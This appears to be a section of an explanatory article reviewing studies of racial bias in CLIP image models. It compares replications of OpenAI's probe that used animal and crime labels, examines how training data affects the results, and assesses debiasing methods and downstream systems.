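In the *Model Card*, OpenAI advises against using CLIP in deployed products, partly because its results vary from one label list to another. This advice covers even image search in a constrained setting, unless the developer has tested the model thoroughly for that purpose with a fixed set of labels. A search box that accepts any phrase can't meet that condition. OpenAI also says use should be limited to English, the only language in which it deliberately trained and evaluated the model. OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use even by companies that ignore this advice.

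## Repetitions on public and later models

Two teams repeated the denigration probe on versions of CLIP that anyone can download, and neither reproduced OpenAI's best-known result. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) tested ViT-B/16 in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested ViT-B/32 in *Mind the Gap*. Both used OpenAI's 21 labels on FairFace's validation set of 10,954 photographs. The table gives the percentage of each group that received each kind of label.

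| FairFace race | Non-human, ViT-B/16 | Non-human, ViT-B/32 | Crime, ViT-B/16 | Crime, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 15.5 |
| Indian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Latino | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| East Asian | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

OpenAI reported non-human labels for 14.4% of Black faces. The validation set contains roughly 1,500 Black faces, and about three of them received such labels in one repetition and one or two in the other. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large.

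The pattern was different for crime labels. ViT-B/16 gave them to White faces about as often as OpenAI's model had, but the rate for every other group fell by more than half. The rate for Indian faces fell furthest, from 24.4% in OpenAI's test to 2.7% and 1.2% in the two public models. Both models were 9 to 15 times as likely to give a crime label to a White face as to a Black face.

This pattern fits the idea that CLIP treats White people as the default and falls back on "suspicious person" when the list has no plain "person". The five groups that received crime labels less than 3% of the time in Liang and colleagues' test are the same five for which Wolfe and Caliskan found that ViT-B/32 rarely ranked plain "person" above a race label. Liang and colleagues' results also lack the high rate for Indian faces that counted against this explanation in OpenAI's results. The explanation is still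 a hypothesis, because neither team reported which of the three crime labels the White faces received.

### Why the animal labels disappeared

Model size does not appear to explain the difference. OpenAI tested the larger ViT-L/14, and Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, ran the public version of that model on FairFace and found crime labels on 13% of faces and non-human labels on 0%. They give only overall rates, rounded to whole numbers, but these are enough to show that the public model did not reproduce OpenAI's non-human figure for Black faces. A rounded 0% means less than 0.5% of all faces, so even if every face with a non-human label were Black, the rate for Black faces could not exceed about 3.5%.

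The 13% rate of crime labels is close to the overall rate of 13% to 15% that OpenAI's own figures imply. A large public model therefore roughly reproduces CLIP's rate of crime labels but not its rate of animal labels. Size may account for some of the crime labels, since the smaller ViT-B/32 gave them to only 8% of faces in the same study, but it doesn't account for the missing animal labels.

The strength of this evidence depends on which test Al Sahili and colleagues ran, and their paper describes it in two ways. The methods section describes a comparison between the best-fitting crime label and the best-fitting non-human label. If every face had been assigned one or the other, the two rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 13%. The appendix lists all 21 of OpenAI's labels, including the 14 for race and gender, and the other 87% of faces presumably received one of those 14. So the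 test was probably much the same as OpenAI's.

Liang and colleagues' rates for ViT-B/32 work out at 4% to 5% of all faces, compared with Al Sahili and colleagues' 8%. Both papers list identical prompts, so some other detail of the setup must differ. Al Sahili and colleagues also write that they resized images to 336 pixels for ViT-L/14. OpenAI's extra-trained variant uses that resolution, so they may have tested that variant instead of the ordinary ViT-L/14.

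Prompt wording is a better candidate explanation. Liang and colleagues used full phrases such as "a photo of a white man". Berg and colleagues used "a photo of a" followed by the label, because it was standard for CLIP, and noted that OpenAI didn't make its own wording clear. They also tried the bare labels and found that accuracy dropped significantly for all images, but they don't report how many of the extra errors were insults. If OpenAI used bare labels, that might explain why its model assigned animal labels to people. Anyone with the public ViT-L/14 could check this.

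Al Sahili and colleagues argue that wording matters little. They compared "a photo of", "an image of" and "portrait of" on a second set of photographs, and for OpenAI's two models the average bias score on the crime prompts changed by at most 0.011 in cosine similarity. But with CLIP's scale factor, a shift of 0.011 between two labels changes their relative odds by a factor of three. All three templates were also full phrases, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would score bare labels.

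Liang and colleagues' explanation is that OpenAI tested a private version of CLIP. They make the claim in a footnote that points to a discussion on the model's GitHub page, and they don't say how the private version differed. "Private" may only have meant "not yet released". Berg and colleagues, writing in the same year, already had a public ViT-L/14, which they used for other tests. If OpenAI tested those weights, the explanation must be the wording or some other part of the setup. If it tested different weights, outsiders can't settle the matter. OpenAI could settle it by publishing its prompts and naming the exact version.

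Another experiment by Liang and colleagues makes it more plausible that two similar models could give such different results. Their paper is mainly about the separation between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors, which occupy two regions with centres 0.82 apart. The researchers moved all the vectors along the line between the centres, rescaled them to their original length and ran the denigration probe again. The table shows the percentage of faces that received each kind of label at three distances.

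| Distance between centres | Non-human, Black | Non-human, White | Crime, Black | Crime, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 23.0 |
| 0.82 (unchanged) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 15.5 |
| 1.29 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

Simple arithmetic on the vectors raised the non-human rate from almost nothing to about 40%, with the same model, photographs and labels. The change was drastic and also cut the model's accuracy on the task from 58% to 41%, so nobody would use CLIP that way. Still, a near-zero rate in one version doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next. The shift affected Black and White faces almost equally, whereas OpenAI's model gave animal labels to Black faces nearly three times as often as to White faces. A change like this in the vectors might explain a high rate, but it doesn't explain the racial gap.

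### Models trained on other data

DataComp (2023), which trained CLIP-type models on web data it had filtered itself, also found almost no animal labels. The rate was at most 0.1% in any subgroup, although crime labels were common. The two kinds of label were tested separately, so crime labels can't have drawn faces away from the animal labels, as they might have in the other tests.

However, at least one study, by Hazirbas and colleagues, found that CLIP was more likely to associate darker-skinned people with non-human classes (cited in Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, *From Global to Local*, 2025). The near-zero rates on FairFace therefore don't show that the association is gone from every model and image set.

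Birhane and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects the use of these labels. They compared 14 OpenCLIP models, which other researchers had trained on the public LAION datasets of 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs. Each model classified 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database as "human being" or one of OpenAI's seven insulting labels. The portraits show volunteers with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, who reported their own race and gender.

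The rate of non-human labels was again close to zero, but the rate of "criminal" labels was higher. The table shows how often each group was labeled "criminal", first with 400 million training pairs and then with 2 billion.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
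| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the probability of a "criminal" label rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger models, and fell by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. These figures are percentage points, so the relative changes are different. In ViT-L/14, the rate rose more than sixfold for Black men, and from about one in fifty to more than two in three for Latino men. The reported decreases apply only to ViT-B/32. In ViT-B/16, the rate fell by 40 points for Black men and 46 points for Latino men.

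In ViT-L/14, as the rate of "criminal" labels rose for Black and Latino men, the rate of "suspicious person" labels fell by 65 points for Black men and 75 points for Latino men. With the larger dataset, the model mostly switched from one crime label to another for these men. OpenAI counted all crime labels together, and by that method the rate for Black men would hardly have changed.

The combined crime rate rose only for women, by about 55 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. A fall in the "human being" rate matched almost all of the increase. The change for Black and Latino men still matters, because "criminal" is a worse label than "suspicious person", but the claim that more data made the large model criminalise them leaves out the rise for women.

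The experiment also bears on whether a neutral label would have protected adults in OpenAI's test. Its list included "human being", but the crime labels often scored higher, perhaps because few people would caption a photograph "human being". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using a synonym, or changing the template or model, could easily reverse their results, so the experiment doesn't show that "person" would fail too.

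These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the list had one harmless label against seven insulting ones, and no labels for race or gender. The pictures were also unsmiling, evenly lit portraits, which may look more like police photographs than holiday snapshots do. That could raise the rate of "criminal" labels for everyone.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* provides some evidence that details of this sort matter. Hausladen and colleagues used computer-generated faces to vary race, gender, age, expression, lighting and pose independently. Expression affected CLIP's social judgements more than age did. Race and gender still had effects of their own, and CLIP's judgements of Black women were extreme across ages and expressions. Because the researchers controlled every feature, the study is better evidence that race and gender themselves cause the differences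 than any test on found photographs. But it used words for character and status, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP would assign the labels "gorilla" or "thief".

Birhane and colleagues' models differed in more than the amount of training data. LAION's makers had used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to discard images that matched their captions poorly, and they loosened the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Training settings such as batch size may also have differed. Several of the 14 models were saved one pass apart during the same training run, so the study covers fewer than 14 separate runs. Only one ViT-L/14 was trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs, so the finding about large models depends on a single run.

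Al Sahili and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models on FairFace and found no comparable jump. ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to 3% of faces with either amount of training data. The researchers pooled the crime labels, so a swap from "suspicious person" to "criminal" would not change their figures.

The gap between races did widen in the large model. For each pair of races, Al Sahili and colleagues calculated how much the higher rate of crime-related labels exceeded the lower one. The average excess grew from 276% to 402% in ViT-L/14 and shrank from 164% to 130% in ViT-B/32. The direction of these changes matches Birhane and colleagues' results, but with rates this low, a few faces can change the ratios considerably.

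Al Sahili and colleagues draw a simpler conclusion, that more LAION data makes OpenCLIP more biased. They also write that the ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion pairs has the highest crime rate, but their table gives that model 3%, tied for the lowest figure on FairFace. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the highest, at 13%.

The table does support their main conclusion that the source of the data matters. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the OpenCLIP version trained on 400 million pairs have encoders of the same size and were trained on about the same amount of data, yet their rates of crime-related labels are 13% and 3%. Because OpenAI's dataset is still secret, nobody outside the company can trace the difference to particular pictures or captions.

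### Attempts to remove the bias

Berg and colleagues ran the probe mainly to test a remedy. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and added two learned vectors before each text query. A second, small network predicted a person's gender from how well their photograph matched phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", and they trained the vectors to make these predictions inaccurate. At the same time, they trained the vectors on ordinary captioned pictures to keep CLIP useful.

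In ViT-B/16, this kind of debiasing cut the share of White faces classified into crime-related categories from 26.9% to 14.9%, and of Black faces from 3.0% to 1.7%, even though the training used only gender labels. The share classified as non-human stayed low but worsened, rising from 0.2% to 0.8% for both groups.

Al Sahili and colleagues got a much worse result from another method, Bias Prompts, which finds the directions in CLIP's text vectors that represent gender and race and removes them from every label. On FairFace, the share of faces given crime labels rose from 8% to 28% with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and from 13% to 30% with ViT-L/14.

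A likely reason is that 14 of the 21 labels describe little besides race and gender. Once the method removes that information, "white man" and "black woman" no longer fit anybody especially well, while "criminal" loses much less of its meaning. The method's designers meant it for queries such as "doctor", where race and gender should be irrelevant, so this test may be unfair. Developers could still run into the same problem if they apply the method to a whole label list.

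The same result shows how a fairness score can mislead. In ViT-L/14, Bias Prompts reduced the average gap between races from 528% to 98%, but the model gave insulting labels to more than twice as many people as before.

Liang and colleagues' adjustment was gentler. Moving the image and text vectors slightly further apart, from a distance of 0.82 to 0.97, lowered the rate of crime-related labels for White faces from 15.5% to 13.2% and reduced the combined rate of insulting labels for every race. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but most of the problem remained. The 40% at a distance of 1.29 shows the risk of moving the vectors too far apart.

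### Systems built on CLIP

Many developers use CLIP to process images in a larger system, such as one that writes captions or answers questions about pictures. Ramos and colleagues tested whether a more biased CLIP makes the larger system more biased. They took ten CLIP-type models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same language model, and trained only a small network between the two.

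Ramos and colleagues then compared the bias of each original model with that of the finished system, using 28 combinations of measures and personal attributes. None of the correlations was statistically significant; the strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). Their explanation is that training makes the different image models converge on representations the language model can use. The average similarity between the models' internal representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994.

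That is weak evidence that bias doesn't carry over. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models may also have converged on the same bias. The experiment compared them with one another, so a bias common to all ten would not appear as a correlation.

The study didn't use the animal and crime labels either. It measured, for example, whether captions were equally good for men and women, or for lighter and darker skin. It also doesn't apply to image search or zero-shot classification, where developers use CLIP's scores directly, without further training. For those uses, Ramos and colleagues cite work by Ghate and colleagues, who found that CLIP's biases do affect the results.
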